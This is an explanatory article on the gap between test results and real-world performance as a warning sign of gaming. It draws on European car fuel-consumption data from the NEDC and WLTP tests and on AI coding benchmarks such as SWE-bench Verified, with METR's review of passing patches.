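# The gap between benchmark scores and field performance as a warning sign of evaluation gaming

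## What the gap between test and field performance is

Many products come with the result of a standard test. A new car in the European Union has an official fuel consumption value from a laboratory test. Developers of new AI models publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Buyers and regulators treat these results as estimates of field performance, which is how well the product works for its users outside any test. The gap is the difference between the test result and field performance.

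The size of the gap and its trend over time are separate facts. If cars always burn 15% more fuel than their official value, a buyer who knows this can estimate real consumption by adding 15%. But if the excess grows with every model year, drivers are not getting part of the reported improvement, possibly because makers have been working on the test result more than on the car.

The longest record of this gap is for cars. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares official fuel consumption figures with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. For the average car in the data, official consumption fell by more than a third, from 6.2 litres per 100 km among cars released in 2006 to less than 4 among those released in 2014. Consumption on the road fell by only about a tenth, from 6.5 litres for 2008 releases to 5.9.

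AI coding offers a shorter and weaker parallel. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch (a change to the code), which an automated grader tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter such a project, to review patches that had passed the grader. On the 95 problems in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, had 30 passing patches and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had 63. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that, across five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate and rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. The evidence for a gap is good, but the evidence that it was widening is weak. The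 9.6-point estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it shrinks to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### Gaming, overfitting, contamination and saturation

A benchmark is useful as a stand-in for work that nobody could test exhaustively. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for this: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark is about.

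Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, breaks the first condition. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens it to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a case from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the programming-contest site Codeforces had added before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones.

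The second condition can fail even when the model has never seen the test and nobody has tried to cheat. Eriksson and colleagues describe such a case, an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. But it had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance dropped by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains from the data.

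Overfitting means fitting a system to the particular items of a test, so that it scores higher on them than on new items of the same kind. This can happen unintentionally. A developer who builds twenty versions of a model and keeps the highest-scoring one has selected partly for ability and partly for luck on those items. Contamination can also produce this gap by accident. The SWE-bench problems, for example, come from public code repositories that many developers use as training data anyway.

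Gaming is raising a test result by means that do not improve, or barely improve, what the test is meant to measure, whether or not the rules allow it. Unlike innocent overfitting, it involves someone trying to raise the score. Testing the system on fresh items of the same kind exposes overfitting, but it misses some gaming. A carmaker that tapes over the seams of a test vehicle to cut its air resistance can get the same result in the next test by taping them again. A developer that drills a model on the multiple-choice format may raise its score on any multiple-choice test without making the model more useful. The two categories overlap when a developer deliberately trains on leaked test items, which is gaming by overfitting.

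Goodhart's law describes the motive for gaming: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart first proposed the law about monetary policy.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish systems. Developers then tend to move to a harder benchmark, as the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* observed of the shift away from SWE-bench Verified. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a high score on a saturated benchmark mostly reflects mastery of its easy and middling items, which least resemble real work. This can open a gap between test and field performance without any gaming or overfitting.

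### The formula for cars, and a trap in it

For cars the standard definition is

gap = (road value − official value) / official value

Both values are in litres per 100 km, or in grams of CO2 per km, which is nearly equivalent because almost all the carbon in the fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2. The formula has stayed the same across two decades of European data, up to Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*

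Suppose a car has an official fuel consumption of 5.0 litres per 100 km but uses 6.0 on the road. The gap is 1.0 / 5.0, or 20%. Its successor has an official value of 4.0 and uses 5.6, so the gap is 1.6 / 4.0, or 40%. Official consumption fell by 1.0 litre but road consumption fell by only 0.4, so 60% of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

Now suppose the road value always exceeds the official one by exactly 1 litre, perhaps because the laboratory test leaves out equipment that draws a steady amount of power. The official value again falls from 5.0 to 4.0, and the road value falls from 6.0 to 5.0. Drivers get the full promised saving, but the gap rises from 20% to 25% because the same litre is divided by a smaller official value.

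| Case | Official value | Road value | Gap | Saving on paper | Saving on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road gains lag behind | 5.0 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 5.6 | 20% → 40% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Constant excess of 1 litre | 5.0 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 5.0 | 20% → 25% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Constant gap of 20% | 5.0 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 4.8 | 20% → 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The average percentage gap can grow even when carmakers do nothing new to the test. In *Real-world fuel consumption of passenger cars*, van Gijlswijk and Ligterink (2018) of the Dutch research organisation TNO fitted a straight line to petrol cars sold in 2016. They found that road CO2 was about 0.98 times the official value plus 45 g/km. A car with an official value of 130 g/km would then emit about 172 on the road, a gap of 42 g/km or 33%. A car with an official value of 100 would emit 143, a gap of 43 g/km or 43%. If a country's buyers switched from the first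 car to the second, its average gap would rise by ten percentage points.

The remedy is to look at the excess in litres or grams as well as in percent. Reynaert and Sallee repeated their European analysis in litres and still found a clear upward trend, so the increase was real, though a percentage alone would have overstated it.

### Why AI has no equally simple formula

Benchmark scores and field performance don't share a unit, unlike a car's fuel use, which can be measured in litres both in a laboratory and on a motorway. A benchmark score is the percentage of tasks chosen by the benchmark's designers that met their scoring rule, while success for a user might be a bug that stays fixed. Subtracting one from the other gives a number without a clear meaning. METR asks whether a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues, which cannot be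 determined from the score.

METR avoided this problem by having both the grader and project maintainers judge the same patches, so that both results could be expressed as the share of problems solved. As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68%. This reasonable correction reduces the average difference between grader and maintainers by nearly a third, from 35 points to 24. The reviews still only approximated field performance, because they were hypothetical and concerned old issues, and because the models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise after feedback.

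Whether the gap appears to grow or shrink also depends on how percentages are compared. Suppose a model goes from 80% to 90% on a benchmark while its users' success rate goes from 40% to 50%. Both rose by 10 percentage points, so by that measure the gap held steady. But successes rose by an eighth on the test and a quarter in the field, which suggests the gap narrowed, while failures fell by half on the test and only a sixth in the field, which suggests it widened. Saturation makes this worse, since a score close to 100% has almost no room left to rise. The gap can then narrow just because the test can't register further improvement.

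*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to put different benchmarks on one scale. It then estimates AI models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading developer has publicly reported a score and once from the rest. If developers were tuning for the benchmarks they advertise, the first estimate should be higher. The difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against widespread gaming, but because the method only compares benchmarks with each other, it would not reveal a weakness common to all of them.

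### Four places a gap can come from

A test's conditions and criteria may differ from those of real use. The NEDC, the European laboratory test that the WLTP began to replace in 2017, included a lot of idling and low-speed driving and was run with the air conditioning off, while drivers spend long stretches at motorway speed. In coding, the automated grader checks whether tests pass, but maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

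The gap can change when the conditions of use change, even if the test stays the same. In March 2020 the Netherlands cut its daytime motorway speed limit from 130 to 100 km/h. Steinmetz, Onverwagt and Bhoraskar (2025) estimate in *Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* that this lowered the CO2 emissions of petrol and diesel cars by about 3%, which narrowed the gap without any change to the cars or the test. A similar change in how AI is used could widen or narrow the gap. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI systems write and review more of the code, and stricter standards would widen the gap even if the patches stayed as good as before.

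Makers may also fit the product to the test. Reynaert and Sallee list tricks used in European laboratory tests of cars: removing optional equipment to save weight, taking off side mirrors, and over-inflating the tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid carmakers to submit modified vehicles. Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car stands still, are harder to classify. They save fuel in traffic, but they save more in a test with a lot of idling, and whether fitting one counts as gaming depends on how strictly one reads "barely improve". Training on a benchmark's items, deliberately or by accident, is another way of fitting the product to the test.

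Finally, either measurement may be wrong. Dutch drivers type their odometer readings into the fuel pump by hand and often get them wrong. In AI, the benchmark score can be faulty. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of those tasks rejected correct solutions, which lowers the score, and others accepted incomplete ones, which raises it. If the estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

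Several of these causes usually act together. *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* (Ligterink, Smokers et al., 2016) found that no single category of cause could fully explain the growing gap for European cars, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that documented the gap, stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested carmakers had done anything illegal (ICCT, 2013). Three years later, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, Fortune covered a new report in the same series under the headline "Europe's Carmakers Are Cheating More and More on Their Fuel Claims" (2016).

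There are three competing views of what a widening gap means. The first is that a gap is evidence of gaming if it widens after money or regulation comes to depend on the test. Reynaert and Sallee interpret the Dutch data this way. The second is that the gap widens because the test is unrepresentative, so products can improve on it in ways that matter little in use, without anyone intending to deceive. The third and most demanding view is that a gap can at most raise suspicion, and that gaming can be established only by directly inspecting the product and how its maker tested it.

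## How the gap is measured for cars

In all three views, the gap for European cars has widened, but the rate depends on whose driving is included in the average and how the analyst weights it. For combustion cars registered between 2021 and 2023, one way of averaging the same records gives an increase of about 1.5 percentage points, and another gives about 4.

### How a car gets its official value

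The official value comes from a laboratory, but the procedure starts outdoors. On a flat, straight track a driver brings the car up to speed, shifts into neutral and lets it roll while instruments record how quickly it slows. This is the coast-down. Only air resistance and friction slow the car, so its mass times its deceleration gives the total resistance at each speed. Engineers then fit a curve to the results:

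F(v) = f0 + f1·v + f2·v²

Here F is the resistance and v is the speed. The constant f0 is mostly the rolling resistance of the tyres, and the last term is mostly air resistance.

In the laboratory, the car's driven wheels sit on rollers (a rolling road), which resist them with the force that the curve gives for each speed. A driver follows a prescribed speed cycle on a screen, second by second. Analysers measure the CO2 in the exhaust, which gives emissions in grams per kilometre and, using the fuel's carbon content, fuel consumption in litres per 100 km.

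Any error in the coast-down carries over into the laboratory. If a 1,500 kg car takes 10 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h, it decelerates at 0.28 metres per second squared, so the resistance at around 100 km/h is about 417 newtons. If a specially prepared test car takes 11 seconds, the measured resistance is about 379 newtons, and the rollers will apply 9% too little resistance at that speed.

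The NEDC cycle lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h, reaching 120 km/h. The WLTP lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 km at an average of 46 km/h, reaching 131 km/h. It also accounts for the weight and drag of optional equipment, which the NEDC ignored. The European Commission introduced the WLTP to represent real driving better, and EU law now also requires national authorities to check official values by testing cars already in use. Some gap is still expected because the WLTP is a laboratory test at a controlled temperature with the air conditioning off.

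### Who supplies the road data

Travelcard, a Dutch company, supplies business drivers with fuel cards. The card records the litres at each fill and the driver enters the odometer reading, so consumption is the litres divided by the distance since the last fill. Reynaert and Sallee took their Dutch figures from such records. The recorded litres are reliable because someone has to pay for them. But many of these drivers have a company car, don't pay for the fuel themselves and spend a lot of time on motorways, all of which tends to raise the gap.

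The make-up of the fleet matters too. TNO (2025) found that the road emissions of diesel cars in the Travelcard data had risen since 2022, largely because the cars had become heavier.

Spritmonitor is a free German website where drivers log their refuelling and mileage. Most of them are private owners, and the official CO2 values of their cars are about 10 g/km below those of the German fleet, or 7 g/km for recent cars. People who log every fill probably also watch their fuel consumption more than most. Private ownership and this attention to fuel use should both make the gap look smaller than it is for the whole fleet. The site's main advantage is that its data go back to cars built in 2001.

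On-board fuel meters have been compulsory in new EU cars since 2021. The meter keeps running totals of the fuel used and the distance driven over the car's life, so nobody has to enter the figures by hand. According to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*, carmakers collect the totals over the air or when a car comes in for service, and national inspection centres have also collected them since 2023. The agency uses the vehicle identification number to link each reading to the car's official value, and publishes the results for each car without the number.

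In principle this covers every kind of driver, but in practice it over-represents cars that transmit data wirelessly, which tend to be more expensive, and cars that have already been serviced. Owners can also refuse to share the data when a workshop or inspection centre reads the meter.

The whole scheme also depends on the meter's accuracy, as ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) pointed out. EU rules allow an error of up to 5% when the meter is approved. If the true gap were 19% and every meter read 5% low, the measured gap would be 13%. A constant error would not affect the trend, but a drift of 1% between model years would shift the gap by more than a percentage point. Carmakers supply the meters and collected all the readings that the ICCT analysed in 2026.

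For cars registered in the same years, the gap measured by the meters is 5 to 7 points larger than Spritmonitor's. Díaz and colleagues think ownership is a key reason. In earlier ICCT work, the gap was about 8 points larger for company cars than for private cars, and corporate buyers account for around 60% of new registrations in Europe. A sample with the normal mix of owners should therefore show a gap about 5 points (0.6 × 8) larger than a sample of private cars. This would explain most of the difference, and drivers' habits could explain the rest.

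### From 12.5 million records to one percentage

The ICCT's June 2026 report is the tenth edition of the *From Laboratory to Road* series, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), and the first to use the meters. The ICCT started with 12.5 million records and applied four filters.

The first filter removed records with missing data, an invalid engine type or less than 500 km on the odometer. Another removed hybrids whose totals were smaller than the sum of the figures that made them up. A plausibility filter removed cars with extreme road emissions. For cars that appeared in several years' data, the last filter kept only the reading with the highest fuel and distance totals. That left 7.8 million cars. The percentages below are shares of each year's raw records.

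| | Registered 2021 | Registered 2022 | Registered 2023 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 6.14 million | 4.21 million | 2.12 million | 12.47 million |
| Incomplete or invalid | 7% | 20% | 44% | 18% |
| Inconsistent hybrid totals | 0.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Implausible emissions | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Repeat readings | 29% | 14% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Cars left | 3.85 million | 2.78 million | 1.19 million | 7.82 million |

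Dropping repeat readings removes no cars from the data, but the first filter, which drops incomplete records, does. That filter removed 44% of the records for 2023 and 7% of those for 2021. If the incomplete records came mainly from particular makes or models, the remaining cars would be a different mix in each year, and that would account for part of any difference between the two years.

To find out how many cars each record should stand for, the authors next tried to match each car to the EU's registration data by year, make, model name, fuel, type of drive, engine power, engine size and official CO2 value. Only 0.6% of the cars had no match. They then calculated the gap for each car and averaged the gaps, weighting each variant by its registrations. Without the weights, a variant with 50% of its registered cars in the sample would count five times as much per registered car as a variant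 with 10%.

The Joint Research Centre's *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (Suarez, Tansini, Ktistakis and colleagues, 2025) compares the total road emissions of all cars with the sum of their official values, instead of averaging the gaps of individual cars. Suppose one car has an official value of 100 g/km and emits 130 on the road, while another has an official value of 200 and emits 220. Their gaps are 30% and 10%, which average 20%, but together they emit 350 against an official 300, a gap of 16.7%. The 20% is the gap for the average driver, and the 16.7% is the excess in the total CO2 released into the atmosphere. In the real data the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point.

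### What the plausibility filter could remove

The plausibility filter matters because it can remove the largest gaps, which are the most relevant to a search for gaming. It drops a combustion car if its road emissions are more than three times the official value, or more than 30 g/km below it. A car with an official value of 130 g/km stays in the data only if it emits between 100 and 390 g/km on the road. The upper limit corresponds to about 17 litres of petrol per 100 km, which few ordinary cars use, so most readings above it are probably faulty. The lower limit is much tighter and may exclude some accurate readings from economical drivers, which would raise the average gap slightly.

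The filter can't have created the upward trend. Among 2021 cars, it removed 0.27% of the records that had passed the earlier filters. Even if all of these were real combustion cars with a gap of 250%, putting them back would raise that year's average by about 0.6 points. The same calculation for 2023 gives 0.3 points, so restoring the records in both years would make the rise slightly smaller. In an older ICCT analysis of the Spritmonitor data, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) tested a stricter rule that discarded around 6% of cars as outliers, and average road emissions fell by no more than 0.5%.

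The filter could hide a problem confined to one model. If 5,000 cars of the same type emitted more than three times their official value, the filter would delete them all and the average would barely move. The ICCT lists the deleted records by registration year but not by make, so such a cluster would not show up in the published results. Setting a fixed limit also requires knowing what a normal gap is. The average plug-in hybrid registered in 2023 emitted about five times its official value, so the same limit would have excluded the typical car. For plug-in hybrids, the ICCT instead used a ceiling of 440 g/km.

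### How weighting changes the trend

The 2026 report gives weighted and unweighted figures for the gap for combustion cars, including hybrids without a plug. The unweighted figures are ranges because they include both the car-by-car average and the comparison of totals.

| Registration year | Gap, unweighted | Gap, weighted by registrations | Share of registrations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
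| 2021 | 18.5% | 17.7% | 41% |
| 2022 | 18.9–19.0% | 18.3% | 32% |
| 2023 | 22.5–22.9% | 19.2% | 13% |

Without weighting, the gap rises by 4.0 to 4.4 points in two years, with nearly all of the increase in the second year. With weighting, it rises steadily by 1.5 points.

The difference comes largely from Renault. The 2023 sample contains 344,467 Renaults, which make up 35% of the cars from the 19 largest makes, although Renault had only 8% of those makes' registrations. Its share of the 2021 sample was 10%. Renault's average gap over the three years was 26%, tied with Fiat's as the highest of any large make. Its excess share alone is enough to raise the unweighted average for 2023 by about two percentage points.

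Weighting corrects for this but can't make up for missing cars. BMW registered 380,142 combustion cars in 2023, and 36 of them are in the sample. Variants with no car in the sample drop out of the average, so BMW either hardly counts or is represented by a few vehicles. Its gap was well above average in the two earlier years, so its near-absence probably lowers the 2023 figure a little. Hyundai has 38 cars in the sample and had a below-average gap in earlier years, so its near-absence would raise the figure.

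Weighting by model also doesn't correct for who is driving. The data include a car registered in 2023 only if its readings were transmitted or collected within months. Cars that need a service that soon have covered a lot of kilometres, and many of them are likely to be company cars. If the gap is 8 points larger for company cars than for private cars, raising the share of company cars in the sample from 60% to 75% would raise the overall gap by 1.2 points, which is most of the reported increase. The data don't record who owns each car, so it is unknown whether the share changed.

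The gap for 2021 cars has already been revised once in this way. The Joint Research Centre put it at about 22% from the first readings, with 24% for petrol cars and 17% for diesels. Dornoff and colleagues noted that some brands were overrepresented in that batch and others were missing. The Commission's first published figures were similar, 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, as CarExpert reported. The European Court of Auditors used almost the same numbers to argue that the WLTP still understates cars' emissions, according to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024). The ICCT now puts the gap at 17.8% for petrol and 17.5% for diesel, based on several times as many cars. Weighting explains less than a percentage point of that drop, so the early sample must have been unusual. The 2023 figures may well also fall as more readings arrive.

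The best evidence for a small real increase comes from Spritmonitor, where the gap rose from about 11% for 2021 cars to 12% for 2023 cars. That is roughly the same rise as in the weighted meter data, and it doesn't depend on which carmakers transmit their readings. But the site has only a few thousand cars for each of these years, and its gap levelled off in 2024. The evidence supports a slow widening of perhaps a percentage point or so over two years, and a jump of 4 points is almost certainly an artefact.

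### The series since 2001

A change of a point or two is tiny compared with the changes under the old test. The table shows the ICCT's figures for combustion cars, from the 2026 edition.

| Year of registration | Official test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Spritmonitor | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | Spritmonitor | about 37% |
| 2018 | NEDC | Spritmonitor | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Spritmonitor | about 8% |
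| 2023 | WLTP | Spritmonitor | 12% |
| 2021 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% |

No plausible change in sampling or weighting could account for the whole 33-point increase. The largest source of error identified so far is the mix of company and private cars. Even a complete switch from one to the other would change the measured gap by only 8 points, and Spritmonitor's sample has been mostly private cars throughout.

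The fall from 30% to 8% in 2018 reflects a change of test, because the same road consumption is being compared with a different official value. The Joint Research Centre estimated that WLTP values are about 1.21 times NEDC values, which would reduce a 30% gap to about 7% (1.30 / 1.21 = 1.07), close to the 8% observed. The earlier decline from 37% to 30% is harder to interpret. During the changeover, authorities derived many NEDC values from WLTP measurements by computer simulation, so the later NEDC figures don't all come from the old test as carmakers had previously run it.

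Older ICCT editions reported larger gaps. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported a gap of about 42%, when the ICCT averaged several national sources, including fleets of company cars. Since 2020 the ICCT has relied on Spritmonitor for the long series. If company cars made up half of the older average and had a gap 8 points higher than private cars, they would raise a private-car figure of 37% to 41%. The 42% and 37% figures are therefore compatible, but comparing 42% for 2016 with 30% for 2018 would exaggerate the improvement.

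The conversion from litres to CO2 also changed. Until 2024 the ICCT assumed that a petrol car using 1 litre per 100 km emits 23.4 g/km. The 2026 edition uses the Commission's figure of 22.78, which is 2.6% lower, and the diesel figure fell by 1.8%. These changes have a proportionally larger effect on the gap, because they apply to the whole road value and the gap is only the part that exceeds the official value. A gap of 14.1% for petrol cars becomes 1.141 × 22.78 / 23.4 − 1, or 11.1%.

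Dornoff and colleagues reported that the WLTP gap grew from 7.7% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022, an increase of more than 80%. In the 2026 edition, the 2022 gap is 11% to 12%, as the new conversion would predict. The conversion should also have lowered the 2018 gap to about 5%, but it is still around 8%, so some other revision, possibly the new rules for outliers, must have offset it. These changes cut the reported growth over the four years from more than 6 points to between 3 and 4, even though both editions used the same website. The 2018 figure had also changed earlier, from 14% in a 2020 edition based on 526 cars to 7.7% once about 15,200 cars were available.

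The change from Spritmonitor to meters also creates a break in the ICCT's estimate of the fleet's CO2 emissions on the road. Díaz and colleagues report that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission vehicles, fell by 16%, while road emissions fell by only 1% and rose by 2% between 2020 and 2023. For combustion cars, the estimates up to 2020 use Spritmonitor's gap, and those from 2021 use the gap measured by the meters, which is 5 to 7 points higher for the same years. The switch alone would raise the estimate by about 5%, so road emissions may have fallen slightly since 2020 and by around 6% since 2018. That is still far less than the fall in official emissions, partly because plug-in hybrids with very low official values had entered the average.

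The EEA's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), published on 3 September, adds cars registered in 2024. The EEA says that, after cleaning, the data cover 9.0 million cars, with readings from 58 manufacturers and 22 member states. The campaign group Transport & Environment uses the new data in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which gives average road emissions of 169 g/km for combustion cars registered in 2024. Its figures for the previous year imply about 166. This increase is not yet evidence of a wider gap, because heavier or more powerful cars would also raise the official value. The 2024 cars are also the newest in the data, and the gap for the 2021 cars came out several points too high when they were the newest. In addition, the readings now include some from national inspections, unlike the ICCT's three years of data.

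## The view that a widening gap is evidence of gaming

The gap has moved by only a point or two in recent years. Under the NEDC it grew by more than 30 points, and most of that growth came after governments tied financial incentives to the official value. Reynaert and Sallee infer from this timing that carmakers gamed the test.

### The stakes changed and the test did not

The NEDC had supplied the figures for consumer labels and advertising for about a decade before any binding CO2 rule depended on it. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average official CO2 value of each carmaker's new cars. It adopted the limit in 2009 and phased in enforcement from 2012 to 2015. No carmaker met the limit when it was announced, and if they had all left their cars unchanged, the fines would have averaged €1,250 per vehicle. Volkswagen claimed that it spent €100 million for each gram it had to cut, according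 to Transport & Environment's *Mind the Gap 2015* (2015). National taxes added to the pressure. France and Spain began taxing cars by their official CO2 value in 2008, Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010.

Reynaert and Sallee use a simple model of a carmaker to explain why this should lead to more gaming. The carmaker keeps gaming until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

marginal cost of gaming = λD + (p − c + λ)(1 − α)β|D′|

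The first term is what the maker saves on regulation. D is the number of cars sold, and λ is what the limit costs the maker per car for each unit of official fuel consumption. The second term is the profit from extra sales to buyers who believe the official value. It depends on the profit per car (p − c + λ), how far gaming fools buyers (1 − α), what a unit of fuel consumption costs them over the car's life (β), and how strongly sales respond to cost (|D′|).

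Without a limit, λ is zero and gaming is profitable only if it fools buyers. With a limit, gaming is profitable even if every buyer knows the official value is wrong, because the regulator still uses that value. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the car market, a limit roughly triples what a single carmaker gains by gaming while its competitors stay honest. In the published version of their paper, they conclude that buyers also gained on balance, because carmakers passed on part of the savings in lower prices.

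### How the study measured the rise

The Dutch fuel-card company supplied records of 66 million fuel-station visits between January 2004 and May 2015. Removing unreliable odometer entries left 24 million refuellings by about 266,000 drivers, in more than 2,500 types of car. For cars released between 1998 and 2006, the average gap stayed between 12% and 20%, rising slightly after 2004. For cars released in 2014, it was almost 55%.

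The mix of cars and drivers also changed over these years, so Reynaert and Sallee fitted a regression to the individual refuellings:

gap = release year + fuel + model + f(distance) + g(date, age) + error

- **Release year** is the quantity of interest. Its coefficient for 2014, for example, is the number of points by which the gap of cars released in 2014 exceeds that of cars released in 1998 or earlier, other things being equal.
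- **Fuel** separates diesel from petrol cars, so that a shift towards diesel doesn't look like a trend.
- **Model** gives each model, such as the Volkswagen Golf, its own constant. The release-year effects then come from comparing newer and older engine versions of the same model.
- **Distance** is a cubic function of how far the driver travels in a year, since people who drive a lot tend to drive differently.
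- **Date** gives each calendar month its own constant, which absorbs weather, congestion and fuel prices. The regression can separate this from the release year because cars from 2008 and 2009 were both on the road in 2010.
- **Age** allows for fuel consumption changing as a car gets older. Only some versions of the regression include it.

| Release year | Rise with main controls (points) | Rise with age added (points) | EU limit |
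|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.8 | 0.3 | |
| 2007 | 8.4 | 4.4 | Announced |
| 2009 | 13.7 | 8.7 | Adopted |
| 2011 | 18.3 | 12.3 | |
| 2012 | 28.7 | 22.1 | Enforcement begins |
| 2014 | 40.7 | 33.7 | |

The age estimates need an extra assumption, because a car's age is the date minus its release year and a regression can't separate the effects of all three without one. Reynaert and Sallee assumed that the release year had made no difference before 2006. But with the main controls, the gap had grown by about half a point per release year before then. Under their assumption, this growth counts as an effect of age and is subtracted from later cars as well. By 2014 the subtraction comes to roughly 6 points, which is most of the difference between the estimates of 41 and 34. Reynaert and Sallee also found no age trend within individual engine versions, which supports the higher estimate. Both estimates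 have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the rise.

The largest one-year increase, about 10 points, came in 2012, the first year of enforcement. The start of the rise matches the policy less closely, because the gap was already growing slowly before the 2007 announcement and some cars released in 2007 had probably taken their official test before it. Carmakers were already under some pressure by then from the voluntary commitments that the mandatory limit replaced.

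Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the improvement in official fuel consumption since the policy began did not occur on the road. Transport & Environment found a similar shortfall of 63% for private motorists. If the gap had stayed at its 2008 level, the official values would have implied a fall of 35.5 g/km on the road by 2014, but the actual fall was 13.3 g/km. The two calculations use different groups of drivers, which makes the size of the shortfall credible, but neither identifies its cause.

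### Whether drivers could be the cause

People may drive less carefully, or use the air conditioning more, when their car is cheap to run. If so, the gap between test and on-road fuel consumption would widen as cars became more efficient, even without gaming. Reynaert and Sallee tested this by comparing diesel and petrol cars. Diesels are about 30% more energy-efficient, so if drivers were responding to lower running costs, diesels should have a larger gap that grows faster. They found no such pattern.

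This is a weak test in a sample where employers pay for most of the fuel, because neither group of drivers has much reason to respond to its cost. But for the same reason, cheaper driving is unlikely to explain the rise in this sample.

Other data support the same conclusion. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) compared Spritmonitor users by their self-reported driving style. The gap was about 9 points lower for economical drivers than for balanced drivers, and about 7 points higher for speedy drivers. These differences changed little over time, while the average gap on the site grew from 8% in 2001 to 37% in 2014. Even if every driver had switched from economical to speedy, that would explain only 16 of the 29 points of growth.

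Tests by the Spanish car website km77.com are closer to a controlled experiment. The same person drives every car around a largely unchanged 500 km route with the air conditioning off. The gap in these tests still rose from 37% in 2010 to 47% in 2014, though the site tested only about 45 cars a year. Tietge and colleagues also checked whether the fall in official values had inflated the percentage. A constant excess of 15 g/km would have raised the gap from 8% to only 12%.

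The gap often jumped when a carmaker replaced a model. Transport & Environment reports that the Golf's gap rose from 22% in 2012 to 41% in 2014, after a new version came out at the end of 2012. The Mercedes C-Class rose from 37% to 53% in the year of its relaunch. Roads and driving habits don't change on a model's launch date, so the cause must lie mainly in the car or in how its maker tested it. But a relaunch changes both, because the new version brings new technology and a new official test.

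### What the timing cannot show

Ideally, the study would have compared carmakers that had a strong reason to game the test to carmakers that had little. Reynaert and Sallee explain that the EU rules made this impossible. Eight years passed between the announcement and full enforcement, so there was no sudden change to compare before and after. The test itself did not change abruptly until 2017. The limit applied to a carmaker's average, which gave it a reason to lower the official value of every car it sold. Makers of heavier cars had a higher limit, and carmakers could comply jointly, so the pressure was similar across the industry.

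The inference therefore rests on timing and on ruling out other causes. The paper calls its evidence suggestive but adds, "we cannot think of any plausible alternative explanation."

The regression and the other data largely rule out drivers, fuel prices and the mix of cars as explanations for the widening gap, so the view is reasonable on those points. It is less convincing on technology, because engines and stop-start systems that save more fuel in the test than on the road would produce the same pattern. Reynaert and Sallee count installing them as one way to game the test, but someone who considers such technology a legitimate improvement can accept every number in the study and still conclude that there was less gaming.

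The spread of the gap across car types is similarly ambiguous. All ten brands with the most data had a large increase in the gap, and the differences between car types did not grow. This fits the paper's model, in which gaming is mostly a fixed cost, because engineers who have learned to prepare one test car can prepare the next the same way. But a flaw in the test that affected all cars equally would also leave the spread unchanged.

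### The tricks that the test allowed

Independent companies ran the official tests, but the carmakers paid them, and the rules left many details unspecified. The table combines the methods described in Reynaert and Sallee with those in Tietge and colleagues.

| Stage | What a carmaker could do | Why it lowers the official value |
|---|---|---|
| Coast-down | Choose, prepare and over-inflate the tyres | Less rolling resistance |
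| Coast-down | Tape over seams, remove side mirrors and roof racks | Less air resistance |
| Coast-down | Pick a favourable track and favourable weather | The car rolls further |
| Coast-down | Condition the car beforehand | Less friction in moving parts |
| Both | Leave out optional equipment | Less weight |
| Laboratory | Run the engine in for longer | Less friction in the engine |
| Laboratory | Start with a well-charged battery | Less fuel goes into charging it |
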